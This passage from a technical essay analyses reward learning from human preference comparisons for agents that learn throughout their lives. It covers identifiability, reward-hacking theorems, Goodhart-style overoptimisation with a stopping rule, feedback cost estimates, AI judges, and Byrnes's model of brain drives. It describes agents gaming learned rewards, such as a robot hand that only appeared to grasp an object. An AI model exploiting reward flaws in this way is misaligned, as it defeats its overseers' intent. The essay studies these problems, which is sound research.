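| −0.2, −1.2 | −0.2, −0.6 | Tidy | Switch itself off |

If the scale of the learned reward is halved, the robot goes to the attic. Subtracting 1.2 from the reward at every step does not change which activity it chooses, but it makes the total reward over its life negative. A constant can change the robot's behavior, though, if the learned reward applies only in some places. If the reward model scored only what the indoor cameras showed while curiosity worked everywhere, adding a positive constant to its scores would reward the robot for staying indoors.

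If the robot were also driven by curiosity, the 2017 system's rescaling step would set how much people's judgments count relative to curiosity, and the judges would have no say in that balance. The balance could also drift. Once the robot tidied nearly all the time, its learned rewards would hardly vary, and rescaling them to the same spread would magnify small differences until they outweighed curiosity.

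### What complete answers would settle

Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited answers of several kinds.

| What judges provide | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Choices between clips of every length, with known β | Only the rewards of steps that cannot happen |
| Choices between complete runs from the start, with known β | Potential-based shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach |
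| Error-free rankings of clips of every length | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |
| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | The same as for complete runs, plus the scale |

In the first row, comparisons determine the constant as well as the scale because judges can compare clips of unequal length, including a single step against an empty clip. With β = 1, a judge who prefers the step to nothing 73 percent of the time assigns it a reward of 1. It is not obvious how to ask a person to compare a step with nothing. The paper does not resolve what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length, as they do in every experiment with human judges.

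Comparisons determine more about the reward when judges make mistakes, provided they err more often on clips that are close in value. The error rate then indicates the size of the gap, whereas a perfect judge gives the same answer whether the gap is 0.01 or 100. The size of the gap matters when outcomes are random. If a spilled dinner is worth 0, a plain one 6 and a feast 10, a recipe that produces a feast half the time and a spill the other half is worth 5 on average, so the robot should cook the plain dinner. A reward model that assigns the three results 0, 2 and 10 ranks them in the same order, but a robot trained on it would choose the gamble.

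The same theorems also apply when the robot's world changes. Comparisons do not determine the rewards of steps that were impossible when people made them, so a new tool or a new door makes possible steps whose rewards the old answers never constrained. Judges who compare visible results at least determine the rewards of the old steps, but judges who correct for luck, as Knox's full regret model assumes, do not. Suppose the robot spills the tea on half of its pours. Pouring is then worth 5 on average whether a clean pour has a reward of 10 and a spill 0, or the reverse, so a judge of decisions alone would give the same answers under both rewards. When a better gripper raises the success rate to 90 percent, pouring is worth 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that with data of this kind, the learned reward can take any average value for an action whose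 results have changed.

### Rewards that are nearly right

A reward that differs from the true one only by its scale, or by harmless shaping, ranks all policies correctly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined whether a reward could be wrong in other ways and still be safe. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving a policy on the learned reward can never make it worse on the true one.

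The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the learned reward counts only the attic and bedroom, it and the owner's reward are unhackable as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room. They become hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, then earns more learned reward than cleaning the attic 40 percent of the time and the kitchen always (0.5 to 0.4), but it is worth less to the owner (0.5 to 1.4).

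Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so two rewards with different weights must rank some pair of nearby policies differently. The result also holds for the set of policies that score close to the best on the learned reward. Useful unhackable rewards always exist for a finite list of allowed policies, but a lifelong learner keeps finding behavior that would not have been on the list.

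The definition is strict, as its inventors acknowledge. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable even if its only flaw is that it gives no credit for solving climate change, which the robot would never stumble on while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward may therefore never lead to hacking in practice. The inventors still recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before use. A lifelong learner keeps training while in use, so there is no point between the two at which to validate it.

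A reward model that does well on test data will not necessarily produce good behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a plausible learned reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the behavior of some existing policy, and shows that optimizing it can still produce a worse policy than the existing one. This can happen because optimization changes how often the agent visits the states where the reward model is wrong. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except in one room, where it is 10 points too high, and one in 1,000 steps in the test data is in that room. The average error on the test data is 0.01, but if an agent learns to stay in the room, the error is 10 on every step.

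In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that a low enough test error guarantees good behavior. They also proved that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic test sets on which a reward model stays within that level but the agent optimized for it does badly. Penalizing the agent for leaving its starting policy doesn't remove the problem. In the example, the error would have to be about 1,000 times smaller than the harm the designers could tolerate. If the test data included nothing from a room, no test error would be small enough for that room. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a lifelong learner in a new situation until someone judges clips from it. It also explains how Tien's reward models could predict more than 90 percent of comparisons and still leave a robot arm spinning.

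The gap between test data and behavior can grow more slowly than one might expect from the length of a task. Suppose an agent takes a sequence of 20 actions, each of which appeared half the time in the data. Only about one recorded run in a million contains the whole sequence, but each action is well covered. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a bound for learning from preferences that depends on how well the data cover individual situations and actions instead of whole runs. This helps with new combinations of familiar behavior, but not with unfamiliar behavior.

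### When to stop optimizing

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in which policies score higher.

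In a small example, a robot divides its time between cooking, cleaning and idling. Its owner values cooking at 3 per step, cleaning at 2 and idling at 0. The learned reward swaps the values of cooking and cleaning and keeps idling at 0. Training starts with equal time on each activity and always changes the shares in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest.

| Stage | Cooking | Cleaning | Idling | Learned reward | True reward |
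|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| No idle time left | 40% | 60% | 0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Learned reward at its maximum | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 | 2 |

While the agent has idle time left to use, both the learned reward and the true reward rise. Once it has none, it can raise the learned reward only by replacing cooking with cleaning, which lowers the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small artificial worlds with randomly drawn rewards. In 19.3 percent of the tests, the true reward rose and then fell. Agents that gave less weight to the future had less of this problem, which is discouraging for an agent meant to carry out long projects.

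They also proved a rule for when to stop training. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the learned and true rewards, ignoring differences that don't affect behavior. Training should stop when the learned reward gained per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times its initial steepness. In the robot's case, the angle is 38 degrees and the initial steepness is 2.16, so the threshold is 1.34. Along the edge the gain drops to 0.71, so training stops at 40 percent cooking, where the true reward is highest on this path. If the designers had believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.37 and training would have continued past the peak.

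In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 percent on average, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ would begin to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments, and using the threshold as a signal to collect more information about the true reward. Collecting more information suits a lifelong learner better than stopping permanently, but the judges would have to keep the estimate of θ up to date, and if it were too small, the guarantee would fail without warning.

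### How many comparisons a guarantee takes

The results so far assume unlimited data. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how many comparisons are enough. Their algorithm first explores without any feedback, as PEBBLE does, and picks pairs of complete runs that differ in as many ways as possible. People then compare the pairs, and the system fits a reward and finds the best policy for it. The reward has to be a weighted sum of d known features at each step, and the judge has to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Leaving out the length of a run and some fixed limits, the number of comparisons that guarantees a policy within ε of the best grows as

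κ² × d² / ε²

Doubling the number of features or halving the tolerated loss quadruples the number of comparisons required. That number doesn't depend on how many situations the world contains, because the agent learns about those by exploring. This helps an agent that has plenty of its own experience but few judges.

The quantity κ is the biggest problem. It equals 2 + exp(m) + exp(−m), where m is the largest possible difference in total reward between two runs.

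| Largest difference m | Chance that the judge picks the better run | κ² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 485 million |

When one run is far better than another, the judge almost always prefers it, so the answers carry little information about how much better it is. Telling a reward gap of 10 from a gap of 11 means detecting a difference of about 3 answers in 100,000. The possible total reward usually grows with the length of the run, so κ² grows exponentially with length. Comparing short clips keeps κ small, but the judge doesn't see consequences that appear after a clip ends.

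Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem by having judges compare two actions in the same situation by how well an ideal agent could do afterwards. Then m is only the largest loss that one wrong action can cause, which is often small because an agent can recover from most mistakes. The method requires judges to have the kind of foresight that Knox's regret model assumes.

The formula gives a number of comparisons that is sufficient in the worst case, and the robots in the earlier experiments learned simple tasks from hundreds of comparisons. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) gives a lower bound on the number needed in worlds where nothing learned in one situation carries over to another. Ignoring smaller factors, the bound is the number of situations times the number of actions, divided by ε². A lifelong learner can avoid needing separate comparisons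 for each situation only if its features let one judgment inform many others. The theorem by Zhan and colleagues assumes that someone has already supplied such features and that they never change.

### Assumptions that a lifelong learner breaks

Almost all these theorems assume that the environment and people's preferences stay the same and that judges' errors follow a known formula. Recent work relaxes each assumption, usually while keeping the others.

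*DARLING* (2026) handles changing environments by adding a detector to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which restarts when the detector finds that the rewards or the effects of actions have changed. The method does not require advance knowledge of how often changes will occur. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures change by adding up the largest shift between each episode and the next. In both papers, the agent receives numerical rewards, so neither covers rewards inferred from comparisons. Restarting would also carry the same risks for a lifelong learner as resetting its network.

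*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes a limit on how far several judges deviate in total from the true reward, and proves how the agent's losses grow with that limit. The judges' errors need not follow a known formula. But a judge who misreads one kind of behavior for years would exceed any fixed limit. The method also compares each run with one from a known reference policy, which the agent might have surpassed long ago.

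*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) studies decision problems that never end and replaces the reward with a function that determines which of two outcomes is preferable. No single reward can represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but this framework could.

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, let people's preferences change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. At each step the agent offers two options, as a recommendation system might, and learns which one the person prefers. The pair it offers can affect what happens next. Over T episodes, the agent's total excess loss over the best single policy in hindsight grows as T^(2/3), so its average excess loss per episode falls to a tenth when the number of episodes increases 1,000-fold. They also proved that no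 algorithm can do substantially better in general.

This is the closest match to a lifelong learner's changing judges, but the comparisons are between actions instead of clips, and the environment's rules stay fixed. The benchmark is also weak for a long life, since the one policy that does best on average over forty years may serve nobody's preferences in any particular year. The proof assumes that all the preferences are fixed before the first episode, regardless of what the agent does. It therefore doesn't cover cases where the agent's behavior changes the preferences, such as a cooking robot whose owner comes to like instant noodles because the robot served nothing else.

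## Calculating the human feedback a lifetime would need

The theorems describe how the number of comparisons grows, but they don't say how many hours people would have to spend on an agent that learns for decades. The 2017 Atari experiments recorded enough for a rough estimate. For one game, Christiano and colleagues reported these figures, or figures from which they follow:

| Quantity | One Atari game |
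|---|---|
| Length of the run | 50 million steps, or 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second |
| Human comparisons | 5,500 |
| Experience the judges saw | At most 275,000 steps, or 0.55 percent |
| Time per comparison | 3 to 5 seconds |
| Labor for 5,000 comparisons | About 5 hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage |
| Computing | About a day, or $25 |

Labor and computing cost about the same, so Christiano and colleagues thought there was little left to gain from reducing the number of comparisons. Their estimate of the time per comparison seems realistic, since Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 comparisons per hour, or 4.8 seconds each, when they estimated human effort on similar games.

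Suppose a household robot runs for 16 hours a day over 20 years. That is 16 × 365 × 20 = 116,800 hours, or 126 times as long as the Atari run. At 15 steps per second, the robot would take 6.3 billion steps. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how its owners spread them over those 20 years.

### Three ways to spread the comparisons

The simplest assumption is that people keep judging the same share of the robot's experience. The total is then 126 × 5,500, or about 694,000 comparisons. At 4 seconds each, they take 771 hours, or about 19 weeks of full-time work. The judging would cost about $5,600 at the 2017 wage, and the computing for 126 runs would cost about $3,150 at 2017 prices. A capable robot would need far larger networks than an Atari agent, so its computing would probably cost much more than the judging.

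Alternatively, the owners could follow the schedule that Christiano and colleagues actually used, in which the rate of comparisons falls roughly in inverse proportion to time. Adding up that rate over T steps gives

total = 500 + 2,085 × ln(1 + T / 5,000,000)

If the rate of new comparisons falls in proportion to 1/(T + 5 million), where T is the number of steps taken so far, the total after T steps is about 500 + 2,085 ln(1 + T/5,000,000). The 500 are comparisons of the untrained agent's behavior, and 2,085 is chosen so that the total is 5,500 at 50 million steps. For a robot that takes 6.3 billion steps in its lifetime, the total is only about 15,400, which one person could make in 17 hours at four seconds each.

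The owners could also give each new skill its own batch of comparisons. If every skill needs as many comparisons as an Atari game, a robot that learns one new skill a month needs 240 batches over 20 years, and a robot that learns one a day needs 7,300.

| Rule for asking | Comparisons in 20 years | Judging time at 4 seconds each | Comparisons in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rate, as in 2017 | 15,400 | 17 hours | 107 |
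| Fixed share of experience | 694,000 | 771 hours | 34,700 |
| 5,500 for a new skill each month | 1.3 million | 1,470 hours | 66,000 |
| 5,500 for a new skill each day | 40 million | 44,600 hours | 2 million |

The largest total is about 2,600 times the smallest, although every row starts from the same Atari measurements. Even the largest would need only slightly more than one person working full time for the robot's whole life.

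The rows differ in how often they assume the robot meets something that its earlier comparisons don't cover. The fixed share assumes the equivalent of one new Atari game every 58 days, because it gives the robot 5,500 comparisons for every 926 hours of experience. The falling rate assumes that new situations become steadily rarer.

That schedule suits a single game like Pong, but not a robot that keeps learning new skills. If the robot starts learning to cook after ten years and does nothing else for 58 days, it gets as much practice as an Atari agent but only 33 comparisons.

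The rule for asking also determines how far back a store of 3,000 comparisons, the 2017 limit, would reach. In the robot's twentieth year, the store would go back more than 15 years under the falling rate, but only about a month under the fixed share.

The owners could restart the schedule whenever the robot began a new skill, but that is the same as the batch-per-skill rule. Someone also has to decide what counts as a new skill. Folding trousers may need no new comparisons if the robot can already fold shirts, while cooking for a person with an allergy may need many, even if it already cooks well.

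The number of comparisons each skill needs is also uncertain. If learning from earlier tasks reduced it by a factor of 20, as in the experiments by Hejna and Sadigh, learning a new skill every day would take about 2 million comparisons and 2,200 hours over the robot's life. If every skill needed 50,000 comparisons, as the hardest PEBBLE task did, the total would be 365 million comparisons and 406,000 hours, three and a half times as long as the robot's life.

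Old skills may also need new comparisons, because people's preferences change. Suppose the robot learns a skill a day and its owners give each old skill 500 new comparisons a year. By the end of the robot's life, its 7,300 skills are ten years old on average. This adds 7,300 × 10 × 500 = 36.5 million comparisons and nearly doubles the total. The number added grows with the square of the robot's lifetime, because a longer life increases both the number of skills and their average age.

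### Faster agents and many copies

An agent that works on a computer can run faster than real time, unlike a robot that folds laundry. The 2017 agents got through 926 hours of play in about a day. At that speed, a life of 116,800 hours would take 126 days. Judging the same fixed share would then take about six hours a day, seven days a week, which is more than a full-time job.

The delay between behavior and feedback may matter more than the number of hours. When people judged clips in the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, they did so about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps, or 22 hours of play, between sessions. If an agent ran 1,000 times faster than real time, six hours would give it 6,000 hours of experience, or more than a year of the robot's 16-hour days. Those judges could correct an exploit soon after it became common, but an agent with a year of practice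 between sessions could take one much further before anyone saw it.

With a fixed share, running 1,000 copies of the agent multiplies the number of comparisons by 1,000, to 694 million, or about 385 years of full-time work. But if the copies do the same kind of work and share one reward model, much of this judging would be redundant. The falling rate, applied to their pooled experience, would require about 29,800 comparisons, less than twice as many as for one agent. Under the batch-per-skill rule, the copies would need no more comparisons than one agent if they all learned the same skills, but 1,000 times as many if they learned 1,000 different trades. An error in the shared reward model would also be more serious with copies, because all of them would learn from it at once.

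### Preference datasets for language models

Developers of language models already use preference datasets with hundreds of thousands or millions of comparisons, although many of the judgments come from other AI models.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which covers a family of language models from NVIDIA, describes a reward model trained on a relatively small set of 82,000 pairs of responses. Of these, 50,000 came from two public collections, one of them expressly labeled by people. For some of the remaining pairs, the developers asked a stronger language model to write bad answers and a weaker one to write good answers, so the better answer was known in advance and nobody had to choose it. *RightDiff* (2026) started from a pool of about 109,000 pairs annotated by a large AI model.

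*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) used a public mixture of eight datasets with about 796,000 pairs, slightly more than the robot's fixed share. The largest part, 340,000 pairs, came from GPT-4, and another 93,000 came from Reddit interactions.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs, as many as a robot that learns a new skill every day would need over its lifetime. They kept 26 million after filtering. People took part in only the first of two stages, which produced about 1 million pairs, and AI models labeled many of those. In eight rounds, people carefully checked a sample, the researchers trained a reward model, and a program looked for unchecked pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong. AI models then labeled these pairs, using human judgments of similar cases as examples.

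The largest count of human choices comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different AI models. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users. The vote count is twice the lifetime total for learning a new skill every day, but the voters had their own reasons for using the site. Few people would have a similar reason to watch a stranger's robot clean a kitchen. The votes also cover only what visitors choose to ask about, whereas a lifelong learner would need comparisons of whatever it had just started doing.

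So the number of comparisons alone doesn't rule out a learned reward for a lifelong agent. But these datasets mostly contain judgments of text answers, and they are used to adjust models that have already learned from human writing. Their size is therefore a poor guide to how many comparisons an agent that starts from nothing would need.

### Comparisons that take an hour

The calculation so far uses 4 seconds per comparison because an Atari clip lasts 1.7 seconds and anyone can see whether the ball got past the paddle. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, asked experts to rank pieces of work from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and even then two experts agreed only 71 percent of the time.

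At an hour each, the robot's 694,000 comparisons would take about 350 years of full-time work, and the 40 million would take about 20,000 years. A small share of hard comparisons can account for most of the total time. If only 1 percent of the 694,000 each needed an hour from an expert, they would take 6,940 hours, while the other 99 percent would take 763 hours.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert puts the price of one human comparison for a language model at $1 to more than $10. At those prices, the fixed share would cost from $0.7 million to more than $7 million, compared with $5,600 at the 2017 wage. The 40 million comparisons would cost from $40 million to more than $400 million.

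Labor also no longer costs about the same as computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang assume that each piece of expert data costs $100, which puts the 600 examples used to train one database-querying model at $60,000, compared with $360 for computing. They also estimate that the industry spent 3.1 times as much on human data in 2024 as on computing for leading models. This second estimate is weaker because it compares the revenue of whole data-labeling companies with the cost of only the final training runs of a few models. Much of the data also consisted of worked answers instead of comparisons. But the contrast with $36 and $25 is large enough to remain even if the estimates are considerably wrong, and it undermines the 2017 argument that there is little point in saving human effort.

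Experts can't always start when the agent needs them. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, buyers have to book annotators in fields such as mathematics and programming weeks ahead. A small contract costs about $500,000 and might deliver its data in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers tend to throw out more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. A company can plan around these delays when it develops the next version of a product, but a lifelong learner that took up bookkeeping on Monday would practice for weeks before a bookkeeper judged its work.

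Spending more money doesn't shorten the wait for an action's consequences. If a judge can assess a roof repair only after three months of weather, a robot can repair a roof, get a verdict, and try again at most 80 times in 20 years, no matter how fast it runs or how many judges assess its work. A thousand copies could repair a thousand roofs at once, but all of them would wait three months for the first correction.

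The size of a dataset also gives little idea of its quality. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most of the main papers on learning from human feedback don't report how often their judges agreed. Even in the simple Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues observed that people made mistakes on 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. This rate of error caused problems in Montezuma's Revenge but not in most other games.

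### What AI judges change

An AI judge can cost much less. Lambert's figure is less than one cent per judgment, so 694,000 judgments would cost under $7,000, and 40 million under $400,000. Simpler labels cost even less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that people labeled 5,000 TikTok comments as hate speech or not for $416, while GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28. Video of a robot would cost more to process than a short comment. An AI judge could also work around the clock and keep up with an agent that ran faster than real time.

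Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while AI comparisons have little noise but more bias. Replacing human comparisons with AI ones therefore suits a lifelong learner poorly, because only the noise averages out over many comparisons.

Recent comparisons with human graders suggest that current AI judges are useful but far from interchangeable with people. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) had seven AI models grade up to 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. The models' grades were off by 14 to 48 points out of 100 on average, and were mostly too low. Uniform harshness would not affect comparisons, because a judge that takes 40 points off every project still ranks them correctly. The correlations with the teaching assistants' marks, which ranged from 0.46 to 0.74,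 are more relevant. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people and GPT-5.4 ranked the same pieces of work, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.375 when both made comparisons. A smaller version of the model reached 0.611, so a more capable judge is not necessarily closer to people. In *GDPval*, however, an automated grader agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, only 5 percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another.

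People could check a fraction of the AI's answers. In *RLTHF* (2025), people labeled only the 6 to 7 percent of comparisons that the AI seemed most likely to have gotten wrong. Language models trained on the mixture of AI and human labels did better than models trained entirely on human labels. For the robot's fixed share, this would mean about 45,000 human comparisons, or 50 hours of work at 4 seconds each. But *RLTHF* measured success with another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the test would miss any error that model shared with the labeling model.

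Checking comparisons at random is safer in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a model to guess where the mistakes are, but it can easily miss rare ones. Suppose an AI judge makes all 694,000 comparisons and is always wrong about one kind of behavior, which appears in one comparison in 1,000. If people recheck 10,000 comparisons, which takes about 11 hours, they should see the mistake about ten times. If they also make random errors 5 percent of the time, they will wrongly disagree with the AI about 500 more times. To find the AI's mistake, someone would have to notice that about ten of the 510 or so disagreements were alike.

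If the AI mistakenly rewards a behavior, the robot will learn to do it more often, and a later check will find many more examples. A single check at the start of the robot's life would therefore be almost useless. Regular checks have a fair chance of catching the mistake, but only if people can recognize it.

In their second stage, Liu and colleagues also saved effort by keeping a pair without any new judgment if their reward model was already confident about it. This is a sensible way to get through tens of millions of pairs of text, but a lifelong learner would face the same risk as with SURF's pseudo-labels, because nobody would check the reward model's confident mistakes.

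## Evidence from the brain's innate drives

Animals learn all their lives without anyone comparing clips of their behavior. A person can start a new career at fifty, move to another country and change most of their opinions, and their brain keeps supplying its own reward signal. People and other animals are the only working examples of lifelong learners, so they are the best evidence about what kind of reward can drive one. Neuroscientists have measured parts of this reward system, but Byrnes's account bears most directly on learned rewards, and much of it is still hypothesis.

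### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a region learns from scratch. A region that learns from scratch produces useless output early in life and becomes useful through experience, like a neural network that starts with random weights. He calls these regions the learning subsystem. They include the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and make up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the steering subsystem, and genes specify most of its wiring. It runs reactions such as vomiting and goosebumps, and it sends the learning subsystem its reward signals. In an example that Byrnes calls oversimplified, people and squirrels have similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts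 while a human's rewards high social status.

The senses offer some support for this division. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it often means a bird is coming. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognize that shape, but the mouse's experience determines which neurons represent it, so genes can't connect those neurons to an escape circuit in advance. Byrnes argues that the steering subsystem therefore needs its own sensory processing, which would explain why it has a separate visual area, the superior colliculus, and separate pathways for taste and smell. The duplicate pathways are known anatomy, but the explanation is Byrnes's own, and he defends it against the view that the duplication is just clumsy evolution.

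A household robot would have the same problem if its reward model took its input features from a world model that kept learning, as in the example where feature 41 stopped tracking the toys. According to Byrnes, evolution avoided this by giving the reward system inputs that don't change with learning, much as engineers can give a reward model camera images.

Cell types also differ between parts of the brain. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei sampled from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They sorted the cells into 4,998 types, 97 percent of them neurons. They then mapped many of these types onto slices of a mouse brain and counted how many were needed to cover 95 percent of the mapped locations in each region. The midbrain had the highest count, followed by the hypothalamus,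 the pons and the medulla. All four regions belong to the steering subsystem, since the midbrain, pons and medulla make up the brainstem.

Two of the researchers, Chen and Macosko, later offered an explanation in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026). They argue that the learning subsystem grows by copying the same units many times, as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding more of the same layers. The steering subsystem needs a purpose-built circuit for each job. Swallowing alone requires a circuit that fires dozens of head muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway.

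This is a plausible reading of the data, but the cell counts don't establish that these regions compute a reward. They are good evidence that genes specify a lot of detail there, but a brainstem that only ran swallowing, breathing and similar reflexes might also need many types of cells. Chen and Macosko's paper had not been peer reviewed when they posted it. It is also not independent support, because they thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. The contrast with the cortex is imperfect too. *Human neocortical expansion involves glutamatergic neuron diversification* reports greater diversity among neurons in human cortex than in comparable mouse areas, so the human cortex did not grow by copying alone.

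Stimulation experiments give more direct evidence about reward. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseated. In rare human cases, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair or shame. These studies show that small groups of cells can produce specific pleasant or unpleasant states, but they can't establish Byrnes's much stronger claim that all human motives start there.

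### Which drives an AGI would need

In Byrnes's terms, a goal such as getting out of debt is not an innate drive, because the steering subsystem has no concept of debt. The goal comes from drives combined with what the person has learned. He sorts the drives that a designer might build into an AGI into three categories:

| Category | Examples | Do people have them? | Would a future AGI have them? |
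|---|---|---|---|
| A: Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, and perhaps a drive to attend to people, language or technology | Yes | Yes |
| B: Everything else in a typical person's steering subsystem | Compassion, guilt, hunger, pain, fear of spiders | Usually | Only if researchers work out how they function and developers include them |
| C: Anything else a designer might add | Increasing a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes, by default |

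Byrnes doesn't classify reward models fitted to comparisons, but they would fall into his category C, because no animal has an innate drive to behave in ways that human raters prefer in short video clips. One of his examples for category C is a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, though he warns that nobody knows how to build it. Training on comparisons is an attempt to build something like it. The 2017 robot hand that only appeared to hold an object shows how the result can differ from what the supervisor wants.

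Byrnes's Category A drives suggest that comparisons could not supply the whole reward. Byrnes thinks an agent that starts out knowing nothing needs curiosity to get going. PEBBLE's early reward for novelty did a similar job for simulated robots. Byrnes thinks designers could probably switch the curiosity drive off later, since by then an agent trying to invent a better solar cell would look for new information because it had learned that this helps. He also suspects that curiosity alone is too undirected, since an agent might study ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people. Human newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces. So a lifelong learner would probably have several drives, and its designers would have to balance them against a learned reward whose scale the comparisons do not determine.

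Byrnes argues that social instincts belong in category B because some highly intelligent people apparently lack them. He cites high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. If he is right, an agent could become very capable without caring about anyone. Any concern for people would then have to come from a reward model trained on human judgments of clips.

### Fear of a spider nobody can see

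Hardwired reward does not come only from fixed detectors, which makes it harder to compare with a learned reward. For example, the thought that a big spider is somewhere in the room can frighten a person. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains why a fixed detector could not sustain this fear.

Suppose that seeing the spider produces a reward of −10. When the person closes their eyes, the situation is still similar to seeing the spider, so the value function initially estimates −6. But the detector gives a reward of 0 because the spider isn't visible. If we ignore later steps and use a learning rate of 0.1, each occasion moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward zero. After 20 occasions it is about −0.7, and the person has learned to treat spiders as almost harmless when their eyes are closed.

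Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this with a learned predictor, which learns when a spider is visible and the hardwired detector responds to it. The predictor's inputs include the learning subsystem's current thoughts, so it also responds when the person only believes that a spider is nearby. The steering subsystem has no information of its own about a hidden spider, so it passes the prediction on as the reward.

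| Situation | Reward from a detector alone | Reward with a learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Spider in view | −10 | −10 |
| Spider hidden, person thinking about it | 0 | −6 |
| Value of the hidden spider after 20 occasions | −0.7 | −6 |

With the predictor, the value function's estimate matches the reward it receives, so the value function has nothing to unlearn. Byrnes calls this generalization upstream of the reward signal. He thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of such predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, each trained on a different innate reaction, such as goosebumps or crying. The steering subsystem can overrule a predictor when its own senses provide better information, such as when the person tastes something.

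The mechanism can also preserve mistakes. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes discusses the fear of harmless garden spiders. If the idea of a spider triggers a strong bodily reaction, and that reaction then serves as the predictor's evidence that the spider was frightening, the fear may persist through thousands of harmless encounters. People sometimes need carefully planned exposure therapy to unlearn it.

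The evidence for these predictors is suggestive. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, whose writer had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals, calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details" and gives songbirds as the best-understood case that fits it. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memorized song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these responses. These observations show that a brain's reward signal can depend on something the animal has learned and can change with the social setting, but they don't show that people have the predictors Byrnes describes.

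A reward model resembles the spider predictor, because both are trained networks whose output serves as the reward when nothing better is available. New comparisons overrule the reward model much as a visible spider overrules the predictor. But the two usually have different inputs. The household robot that left a tap running behind the shed got no penalty, because the judge's camera didn't point there. If the robot knew that the tap was running, a predictor with access to its world model could have penalized that thought. Judges or some hardwired detector would first have had to train the predictor on cases of wasted water that they could see.

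Such a predictor would still depend on features that drift. In the brain, frequent encounters with the real thing, such as spiders seen every summer, could presumably keep retraining it as the meaning of its inputs changed. A robot's judges, however, might compare clips about wasted water only once in its life.

### Compassion for people who are absent

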